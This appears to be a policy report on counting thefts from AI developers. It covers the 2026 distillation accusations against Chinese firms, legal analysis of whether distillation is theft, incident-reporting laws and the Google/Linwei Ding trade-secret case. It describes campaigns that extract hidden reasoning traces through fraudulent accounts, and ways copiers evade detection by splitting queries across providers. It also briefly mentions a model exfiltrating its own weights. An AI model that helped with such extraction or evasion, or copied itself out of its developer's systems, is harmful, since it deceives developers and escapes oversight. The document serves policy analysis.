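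Anthropic's threat report appeared the same month and covered seven Chinese developers: every company in the advisory except StepFun, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime. Its figure for Alibaba had risen to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The section on Moonshot is mostly about Opus, a different Claude model, and doesn't document any use of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, which would have the records, therefore still hasn't publicly supported the July accusation.

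OpenAI also named Moonshot on 30 September. It had found a campaign in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company gave no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told the reporter it was withholding further details for security reasons.

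### What the companies and Beijing replied

The accused companies have said little to reporters. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's questions about Kimi K3 before publication. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the September advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The Chinese government has responded on their behalf. On 9 September the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance. The same day, the commerce ministry argued instead that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to an article in the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*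 (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

These two defences are somewhat at odds, because Mao's suggests that Chinese companies didn't need to copy anyone, while the commerce ministry's suggests that copying wouldn't have been wrong.

Beijing had already made a similar accusation against American companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported this on 27 July, and Chen and Li recalled the ministry's claim that many American companies had used Chinese models for distillation. The claim may well be true, but it would show a double standard only if those companies had lacked permission. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows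 distillation, so an American company that distilled R1 had permission. Anthropic and OpenAI do not give competitors that permission for their models.

### Reading the September advisory critically

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when at most three of the twelve were available: GPT-4, GPT-4o and a model listed as "GPT-4 Mini". The others, including Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July) and GPT-5 (August), came out too late to have been used to train those first releases.

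The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek kept the same names for its updates, and released a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Those releases would account for most of the list, but part of it still falls outside the agencies' own time window, so either the window or the list is wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, which is late for "mid-2025", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared on 29 September. DeepSeek released an experimental V3.2 that same day, so the only V3 model that could plausibly have learned from Sonnet 4.5 is the final V3.2, released in December.

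DeepSeek became famous partly because it reported spending only about $5.6 million on training V3. The agencies called this figure misleading, saying it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. But the figure describes the original V3 of December 2024, so most of the models on the list, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, cannot have contributed to it. The public did often misread the figure, although DeepSeek's technical report stated that it covered only the final training and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

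Moonshot's list of 18 entries also has some oddities. One entry is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and build on the model, even commercially. Moonshot could have downloaded it and trained on its answers without opening an account or deceiving anybody. Another is GPT-3, a 2020 model whose answers would have been of very little use for training by mid-2025. "Nano Banana" and "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" appear separately, although both names refer to the same Google model. Perhaps somebody compiled the list from names found in files or messages without checking what each one referred to.

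These problems mean that the list can't serve as a count of stolen models, though the campaigns may still have happened. An official should ask the agencies for a corrected version before relying on it.

For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies gave model names, rough dates and the skills each company was after, but no account records or samples of the traffic. Chen and Li complained that the advisory contained no evidence. The agencies may have good reasons for publishing none, since releasing intercepted messages would show the Chinese companies how the Americans had obtained them. NSTM-4 likewise rests on what Kratsios described as information in the government's possession, so readers have to take both documents largely on trust.

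The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, which published exchange counts, time periods and an outline of how it identified each company. The advisory may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic had said in February that it was passing technical indicators to the authorities, and some of the agencies' information may have come from Anthropic. If it did, the two accounts would agree even if Anthropic had made a mistake.

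The agencies' claim about Beijing is also limited. They judged it likely that the Chinese government was aware of the campaigns, but a government can know what its companies are doing without having asked for it. Awareness alone would not satisfy the foreign power condition in Britain's National Security Act 2023, or amount to economic espionage under American law.

### Whether it is theft

The accusers haven't set out a formal argument that distillation is theft, but their statements supply the premises for one:

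1. A model's capabilities belong to the developer that paid to create them.
2. The copier gained access to them by deception.
3. The copying broke the terms on which the developer offered the model.
4. The copying harms the developer.

On this view, the copier has dishonestly taken something valuable that belongs to someone else. Each premise is partly true but open to an objection.

Ownership is the hardest to establish. The copier never obtains the weights, so the stolen property would have to be the answers, which may not be protected by copyright. The American requirement of a human author is as much of an obstacle here as it is for weights. Under the British rule on computer-generated works, the author might be the customer who wrote the question. OpenAI's terms have given customers whatever rights the company has in the answers, while forbidding them to use those answers to develop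 competing models. That makes it hard to argue that a customer who breaks this rule has stolen the answers.

Trade secret law offers the developer more. An answer that any customer can buy for a few cents isn't secret, but a very large collection of such answers might be treated differently. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a hacker had used a program to collect about 43 million life insurance quotes from a website that gave them out free from a private database. An American appeals court held that taking enough quotes could amount to misappropriating the database, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI developer would surely cite the decision. Its opponent would reply that the quotes were pieces of the database itself, whereas Claude's answers are not pieces of Claude's weights, however many are collected.

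Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate for a trade secret, since they appear to meet all three conditions. Most of the campaigns Anthropic described in September targeted these traces, as did the one OpenAI disclosed. An official could reasonably conclude that a company misappropriates a trade secret when it extracts hidden reasoning, but not when it only collects ordinary answers.

The evidence of deception is strong. People opened thousands of accounts under false identities, and Anthropic says that resellers paid for some of them with stolen cards. Yet lying to obtain a service is a different wrong from stealing what the service provides. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to obtain services dishonestly without paying for them in full. Using the stolen cards would fit that offence, and the cards' owners would be victims too. But the American agencies reported that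 Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, so the developers received money for at least some of the answers. OpenAI acknowledged that the people behind the July campaign "did not break our encryption" or get into a database. American trade secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, so the deception matters much more if the material was secret.

Breaching a developer's terms doesn't by itself make copying theft. A tenant who sublets a flat against the lease has broken a contract, and the landlord can sue, but the tenant hasn't stolen the flat. A test based on breach would also catch people who aren't distilling anything. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so a programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude through a reseller to repair a website is breaking its rules. The test can miss copiers too. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts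 of other people's exchanges from data vendors, and a buyer of transcripts may never have agreed to the developer's terms. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported in June that American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation either.

The copier can also argue that this is reverse engineering, which is often lawful, as when a company buys a competitor's product to study it. The *EU directive* on trade secrets lets people study a product that is publicly available, or one that they lawfully possess if they have no valid duty to limit what they learn from it. Lawyers could dispute which category covers a chatbot that anyone in a permitted country can use after accepting its terms. The defence is much weaker for hidden reasoning, because the developer never made it available to anyone.

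A developer whose model is distilled still has the model and can go on selling it, but it may lose customers to a cheaper competitor that skipped some of the work. (The later estimate of distillation's effect on innovation covers how much work it saves.) Lawful competition can cause the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't make the copying theft. Anthropic also worries that copied models lack safeguards against uses such as building biological weapons. If so, the public has a strong reason, unrelated to ownership, to want distillation stopped.

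The AI developers who complain of being copied trained their own models on books, articles and pictures by people who never agreed to it. Fortune (2026) placed Anthropic's February accusation within a debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. An accuser's hypocrisy isn't a legal defence, and a company that has infringed copyright can still be a victim. The charge of inconsistency is harder to answer. If a model may learn from an author's published writing without permission because it learns patterns and doesn't republish the text, the same reasoning seems to let a student model learn from a teacher model's answers.

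A ruling in a case against Anthropic suggests one way to decide the question. In June 2025 the American judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Applied to distillation, the same distinction would allow training on a model's answers but condemn the use of false identities and stolen cards to obtain them. That would give developers much of what they want by treating the conduct as fraud.

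Most of the alleged campaigns are therefore best described as breach of contract and deception. Those that extracted hidden reasoning probably also involved misappropriation of trade secrets, though a court would need to see the evidence. None of it is theft under English law, because information, such as the contents of an exam paper, does not count as property that can be stolen.

### How the decision changes the count

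An official who leaves distillation out is left with the cases in which somebody took files or passed on know-how, and the public record holds only a small number of those. An official who includes it has to choose a unit, and the choice can change the total by a factor of millions. The threat report that Anthropic published in September gives these figures for 2026:

| Company | Period | Exchanges | What the company did with Claude, according to Anthropic |
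|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning traces to train its Qwen models; also got help with its research |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed on its own customers' requests, and collected reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Much the same as Moonshot |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected reasoning traces and, more often, cleaned up ones it already had |
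| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its customers' conversations to produce training data |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges. The report also includes SenseTime and MiniMax, but without a figure for either. Counting by company gives seven cases from the same report.

Exchanges are a poor unit of measurement. The table can't rank the companies because the periods differ. DeepSeek averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day for two weeks, a faster rate than Moonshot's average over its much longer period. The exchanges also served different purposes. When Moonshot sent a customer's question to Claude and presented the answer as Kimi's, it deceived the customer and broke Anthropic's terms, but the exchange became distillation only if Moonshot kept it for training. Anthropic says Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges. The June figure for Alibaba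 shouldn't be added to the one in the table because the two periods overlap by about five weeks.

Comparing campaigns by their number of queries also means little, because each campaign is one incident however many queries it involves, and some answers are more useful than others. Lawfare mentions a case in which Google counted 100,000 queries to Gemini. OpenAI's July campaign involved 16,000 suspicious prompts over two days at one stage, according to Johnson. Alibaba's total is more than 9,000 times that, but 16,000 well-chosen reasoning traces could be worth more to a developer than a million routine answers.

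The sensible unit to count is the campaign, meaning one company's sustained effort to copy from one developer. For each campaign, the official can also record the number of exchanges as a measure of size, whether the copier sought hidden reasoning, and how much of the evidence is public. The count should exclude use of openly licensed models, such as gpt-oss-20b, and ordinary customers who merely live in a country the developer does not serve.

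It makes sense to count these campaigns separately from thefts of files and know-how. Reporting that AI developers suffered 190 million thefts in a few months would mislead readers about what happened, while reporting only a handful would leave out Alibaba. Feryal Clark's answer to Parliament in December 2024 included no separate count, although American agencies say the campaigns against American developers had started by about then.

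## Finding the evidence: what governments monitor

No government seems to keep a register of thefts from AI developers. Officials learn about thefts through channels built for other purposes, such as protecting the public from dangerous models or investigating crime, and they can easily miss one.

### Compulsory reports

The EU, California and New York have written rules that require developers of advanced AI models to report serious incidents. Only the EU's rules clearly cover a theft that injures nobody.

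The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The reporting deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signed the code must send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the unauthorized copying of model weights out of its systems (exfiltration), including by the model itself. The deadline after a death is ten days.

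OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still report serious incidents, and the Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. But the Act defines a serious incident by its effects, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A non-signatory could argue that the theft of a copy of its model weights has none of these effects.

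Even a signatory need not report every theft. It might be a serious cybersecurity breach if hackers took an unpublished training method, but there is no such breach when an engineer remembers the method and changes jobs.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first US state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, such incidents include unauthorised access to, or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". AGORA's copy is unofficial, but a California State Assembly analysis has the same wording.

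A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy all the weights of a Californian company's best model, and the company would not have to tell California until someone was hurt as a result. By then the thief might have had the model for years, and the company would not know it had anything to report until it connected the injury to its stolen weights.

SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A quiet theft of weights isn't a critical safety incident, so the deadline doesn't cover it.

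Another part of the definition might incidentally cover a few thefts. It applies when a frontier model, acting without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or theft that causes more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, including intangible property. If an AI agent broke into a competitor's systems on its own initiative and took a very valuable model, the agent's developer might therefore have to report it, although a lawyer would object that the victim still has its copy and has lost nothing. This part of the law would not apply if a human spy took the same files.

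SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. This tells officials what security measures are in place, but not whether anything has been stolen. Members of the public can report incidents too, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but it will anonymise and combine the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret, so a British official would learn very little from it about theft.

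New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to report anything under it. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasted this with California's 15 days when both laws were still bills. The version that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 covered the theft of weights if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been harmed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's law. If the amendments also added California's injury requirement, New York will receive reports of stolen weights sooner than California does, but no more often.

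Britain has no equivalent. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of essential services report more cyber incidents, and report them faster, but Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords in February 2026 that it "does not specifically bring large language models or AI companies into scope". In the same answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, she explained that an organisation the Bill covers, such as a hospital, would have to protect any AI it uses. By May 2026 the Bill had reached report stage, one of the later steps in the Commons, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Parliament had carried it over into the new session.

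The Bill also covers large data centres. If hackers reached a developer's model through the data centre where it was running, the data centre's operator might have to report the attack, even though the developer would not have to. The operator might not know what the hackers took.

British data protection law requires any company that loses personal data to tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours of becoming aware of the loss, unless it is unlikely to put anybody at risk. This duty would cover the theft of customers' conversations with a chatbot for use as training data, but usually not the theft of a developer's method for filtering those conversations.

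### Reports that companies choose to make

All other evidence in Britain depends on victims choosing to report a theft, with no deadline and no penalty if they don't. A developer can report to the police or to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations under attack. Feryal Clark's answer to Graeme Downie relied on reports like these.

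A company will report a theft only if it notices it and thinks reporting will do some good. It may want help removing an intruder, but it may also worry about how investors and customers will react and whether an investigation would expose the secret further. A small company whose engineer has left with some files may ask a lawyer to write a letter instead.

The NCSC's review for 2025 counted 429 incidents and classed 204 of them as nationally significant, according to POST. Those categories measure how severe an attack was, so they don't distinguish stealing a design from shutting down a warehouse. The NCSC may know how many of the 429 incidents involved AI developers, but outsiders can't tell from the published total.

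### Asking businesses directly

A survey can reach companies that never reported anything. Since 2016, interviewers for Britain's Cyber Security Breaches Survey have questioned random samples of businesses, charities and schools about the previous 12 months. Companies can answer without being identified outside the research team, which removes one of the main reasons for keeping quiet.

The 2025 edition covered 2,180 businesses, excluding sole traders. About 43% had identified a breach or attack, and by far the most common kind was phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message. Interviewers ask the affected businesses what happened as a result, and one possible answer is that assets, trade secrets or intellectual property were lost or stolen.

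That single answer is the closest match in British official statistics to the number Downie wanted, but it is still a poor match. It groups trade secrets with other lost assets. The question also concerns cyber breaches, so a business might not mention a researcher who was authorised to open the files and then took them to a competitor.

The sample is also much too small for this purpose. A government study of the AI sector counted 5,862 AI companies in Britain in 2024, while roughly 1.4 million British businesses have employees. If the survey reached AI companies in proportion to their numbers, about nine of the 2,180 businesses surveyed would be AI companies. Most of those would sell software built on another company's model, and the few companies that train frontier models would probably not be in the sample.

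The government could fix this fairly easily by surveying a few hundred AI companies separately and asking about weights, data and methods one at a time, and about departing staff as well as hackers. But it would still learn only about thefts that the companies had noticed.

### Courts, spies and screening

When a victim sues or a prosecutor brings charges, the court file is often the most detailed evidence available, because somebody has to state what the defendant took and when. In 2024, for example, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. Anyone can search US federal dockets online, but English records are harder to search.

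The only deadlines are the time limits for bringing a case, which run to years. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an American owner has three years to sue after it discovers the theft or should have discovered it. Court files also leave out disputes settled before anyone filed a claim and thieves whom no court could reach.

Intelligence agencies have an advantage over every other source because they can learn of a theft from the thief's side. An intercepted message or an informant in a foreign laboratory can reveal the theft of a model before its owner notices. But agencies look where their governments tell them to, which at present means mainly China, and the little they publish may be hard to turn into a count of thefts. For example, in October 2023 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, told the BBC that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. That figure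 covers approaches in every sector, many of which presumably led nowhere.

Governments also screen people who openly seek access to sensitive technology. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone buying more than 25% of a company that works on certain kinds of AI must get approval first. AI is one of 17 sectors this rule covers, and the government received 1,143 notifications across all of them in the year to March 2025. A separate scheme vets many foreign researchers before they can study or work on sensitive subjects at British universities. Universities can also ask officials for advice about partnerships abroad.

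Screening shows which foreign buyers and institutions are interested in a technology. It doesn't record thefts, and buyers who complete the paperwork are being open about their interest. But screening records could help an investigator later find out whether a suspect had first tried to buy the company.

### What the United States is adding

American officials have concentrated on distillation. According to Digital Policy Alert, the White House memorandum of April 2026, NSTM-4, committed the government to telling AI companies about the foreign actors involved and their tactics, helping companies coordinate with each other, developing best practices with them, and looking for ways to hold those responsible accountable. These commitments do not require companies to report anything to the government.

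Just Security reports that on 24 April the State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign counterparts about three Chinese developers. Britain may well have been among the countries warned, in which case British officials would have learned about the developers' campaigns from the United States rather than from a British source.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell developers what to look for in their own records. One sign is a subscription used more heavily than an ordinary subscriber would need, since the agencies say that Chinese companies share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Another is a new account that goes straight to its maximum allowance, because most new users try a few questions first. The agencies also recommend watching for traffic volumes typical of a large enterprise.

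Innocent customers can show these signs too. A start-up that has just automated its customer service might open an account and use all of its allowance on the first day. The agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so a paying customer who is wrongly suspected could get worse answers without knowing it.

A careful copier can also avoid detection by any one company. The agencies describe campaigns that spread requests over several providers and cloud platforms and switch routes automatically when a company blocks one. If a copier splits its requests evenly among five providers, each sees a fairly busy customer, and only somebody who compared all five sets of records would see the campaign. The agencies therefore want providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records.

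Competitors are wary of sharing information with each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchange some through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but their lawyers aren't sure how much antitrust law allows. Just Security argued that narrow sharing of security information would probably be lawful, but that companies will hold back until regulators confirm this. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission settled a similar worry in 2014 with a joint statement that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing cybersecurity information.

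#### A bill that would require an assessment

Congress is considering a bill much closer to what Downie asked for. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) would order officials to assess how foreign companies copy American models. The version that Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April would give the State Department 180 days to identify the foreign entities behind "model extraction attacks" and the businesses that sell them fraudulent accounts.

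Officials would have to count, as far as possible, the attacks attempted in the previous two calendar years. They would also assess the economic and security consequences of the successful ones, and the strengths and weaknesses of different detection methods. Congress would get an unclassified report 30 days later, possibly with a classified annex, and updates for three years. Developers could send evidence to the Commerce Department in confidence. The State Department would publish the culprits' names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".

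Despite its title, the bill as introduced might not cover the theft of a model in the ordinary sense. Its opening section calls the unauthorised acquisition of weights a threat to national security, but the bill defines an attack as extracting a model's capabilities through "querying", or asking it questions. A hacker who copies the weights, or an employee who leaves with them on a hard drive, doesn't need to query the model. It would be strange for an official count of AI model thefts to exclude these cases.

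The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill a week later. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) describes the amended version as covering foreign entities that illicitly access a model's "technical characteristics" to copy or improve another. Those characteristics would seem to include the model's weights. The budget office expected carrying out the bill to require the equivalent of five full-time employees and to cost $35 million up to 2031, including online platforms for sharing threat information.

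Supporters and critics disagree about how independent the findings would be. Just Security hoped that an official assessment would give the debate a firmer basis than the victims' own disclosures. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) predicted that the public list would probably still rest on disclosures from AI companies, and called for stronger rules on evidence. The critics are probably right about most cases, because the developers hold the account records. Intelligence could provide an independent check, but it would probably end up in the classified annex.

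The Center for Data Innovation also objected that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service, which differ between providers and often change. A developer could raise the number of "attacks" just by rewriting its terms. The think tank proposed counting only systematic extraction that involves deliberate account fraud.

The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Congress, lists the full House vote as pending. The bill's supporters may try to attach it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, the student writer Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

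A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on defending against distillation. Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the legitimate sharing that open models depend on. By October 2026, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, while Congress was still considering whether to have NIST define the term.

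### Britain's call for information

The British government has started asking about stolen models. On 29 January 2026, almost 14 months after Clark's answer, it published a call for information about the computing systems that AI models run on. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists "theft of AI models" first among the possible results of a successful attack, and mentions weights specifically. The science department, the AI Security Institute and the NCSC issued the call, and are running a joint research programme on protecting weights and other sensitive assets.

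Officials asked AI developers, data centre operators, academics and others how they assess the risks to model weights, which threats they consider most significant, and where their defences fall short. Respondents had until 28 February to reply.

The officials did not ask whether anyone had stolen anything. They wanted high-level responses of at most five pages, with no classified material or sensitive security details, and warned that responses might be subject to freedom of information law. A developer whose weights had been stolen would be unwise to say so in such a document. The officials offered to publish, at most, a short summary without names. They could learn from the responses what worries the industry, and reasonably use that to decide what to research, but they can't learn how often theft happens.

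The research might eventually produce better evidence than the responses. Its topics include how to spot data leaving through the very fast connections between AI chips, and which records would help an operator investigate a break-in. A developer with those tools would notice more thefts and could report them.

### Countries that publish numbers

Unlike Britain, South Korea publishes a count of technology leaks. Its police reported 123 cases in 2024, 27 of which involved leaks abroad. Under South Korean law, an organisation that holds a "national core technology" must also tell the government immediately if the technology leaks or if it suspects that a leak may happen, even if nobody has been injured.

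The Korean approach has limits when applied to AI. The officials' list of core technologies leans towards industries such as chips, displays and shipbuilding. The police figure also counts cases that detectives found and pursued, so it can rise when the police assign more officers, even if theft has not increased.

In July 2025, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, released an estimate from the Australian Institute of Criminology that espionage had cost the country A$12.5 billion in the 2023–24 financial year. The estimate covers the whole economy and has no separate figure for AI.

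China, which the Americans treat mainly as a culprit, has AI secrets of its own to protect. Its counter-espionage law, broadened in 2023, requires citizens and organisations to report any spying they discover. Beijing also restricts the export of certain AI technologies. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might give away confidential information. Such instructions try to control what people carry in their heads, which Western reporting rules hardly cover. A democracy would find such control hard to accept, and it doesn't produce public statistics either.

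### Where the gaps are

In the table, "copying through answers" means unauthorised distillation. Coverage is weakest for training methods because the people who steal them usually have permission to know them. Channels marked as possible depend on someone noticing the theft and choosing to act.

| Channel | Model weights | Training data | Training methods | Copying through answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
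| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, within five days for signatories | Only in a serious cyber breach | Only in a serious cyber breach | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Only after death or injury | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably only after death or injury | No | No | No |
| British data protection law | Rarely | If it includes personal data | No | No |
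| Voluntary reports to police or the NCSC | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Cyber Security Breaches Survey | Mixed with other lost assets | Mixed with other lost assets | Mixed with other lost assets, and only after a cyber breach | No |
| Court records | If somebody sues or prosecutes | If somebody sues or prosecutes | If the victim can identify a specific secret | Possible, but the accused are mostly abroad |
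| Intelligence | Possible, mostly secret | Possible, mostly secret | Possible, mostly secret | Yes, partly published |
| Investment and research screening | Only lawful attempts to gain access | Only lawful attempts to gain access | Only lawful attempts to gain access | No |
| Developers' monitoring of customers | No | No | Only if answers reveal them | Yes |
| H.R. 8283, if Congress passes it | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, for American closed models |

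## Counting the known cases

There is no public register of thefts from AI developers, so an official would have to compile one from court files, company statements and news reports. The total is small enough that a few borderline cases could change it a lot, so it helps to decide what counts as a theft before starting.

The count includes a case if it meets three conditions. The victim must build AI models or supply the companies that do. Somebody must have taken weights, training data, training methods (including the design of the computing systems used for training) or source code without permission. And a court document, the victim or a major news organisation must have described what happened. Each incident counts once, however many charges or lawsuits follow. The count starts in 2022, so it excludes older disputes about self-driving cars.

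Each case also needs a status. A case is *proved* if a court has found that the theft happened, *charged* if prosecutors have brought charges that are still pending, *alleged* if the claim comes from a lawsuit, and *reported* if the only evidence is a statement by the victim or a journalist's account.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, as a software engineer in 2019. Ding wrote software that helped graphics chips run AI work efficiently, and his job gave him access to confidential files about the data centres where Google trains its models. He began copying the files on 21 May 2022.

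According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding spent almost a year pasting text from Google's documents into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

Ding's files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the graphics chips it buys from another company, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Later charges added a custom network card. The charges didn't involve model weights or training data. The files come closest to training methods among the things an AI developer can lose.

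In June 2022, a few weeks after the first upload, Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent that winter in China and met investors on its behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In November, with Google still unaware of his work for either company, he pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. A Zhisuan document from that month mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

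Google nearly missed the theft. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but did not mention the hundreds of files he had uploaded earlier. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

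Google learned about the conference in Beijing on 29 December. Its investigators reviewed Ding's network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China. The FBI searched for evidence on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and a grand jury indicted him in March.

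The evidence had been in Google's logs since 2022, but nobody had a reason to look for it until someone heard about a talk in Beijing. Google had missed it despite having guards, badge readers, transfer logs and analysts looking for suspicious behaviour.

#### How much he took

The published figures for this theft vary widely. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) noted that the first indictment mentioned more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000. At a hearing in June 2026, the government put the total at 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. At trial, prosecutors focused on 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese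 Firm*, and grouped the secrets into seven categories.

Prosecutors charged four counts of trade secret theft in 2024. In February 2025 they replaced these with fourteen counts, charging each of the seven categories of trade secrets once as theft and once as economic espionage. A tally of charges would therefore have shown AI theft more than tripling in a year, even though nobody had stolen anything new.

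#### The trial and what happened afterwards

Ding's lawyers told the jury in January 2026 that the documents weren't trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's staff rules into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee," Lora Krsulich said in her opening statement (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). Her colleague Grant Fondo argued at the end of the trial that Ding had never used the files, shared them or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). The defence described the files as personal notes that helped him remember his work.

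Prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that Ding had forwarded Google's secrets to anybody, The Wire China reported, though some early coverage had described him as sharing them with two Chinese companies. The lack of such evidence was no legal defence, but it matters a good deal for judging how far the theft helped a competitor.

On 29 January, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

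That distinction lasted less than seven months. The espionage counts depended on a link to the Chinese state. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, and argued that he meant to work with two entities the Chinese state controlled. But the uploads they had presented as the theft ended in spring 2023, and Judge Vince Chhabria didn't see how plans from that autumn could prove what Ding had intended months earlier.

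Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, after making those plans. The judge replied that they had never told the jury this download was a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences.

In June Judge Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or order a new trial, and on 20 August he threw out the seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven theft convictions stood. In the ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

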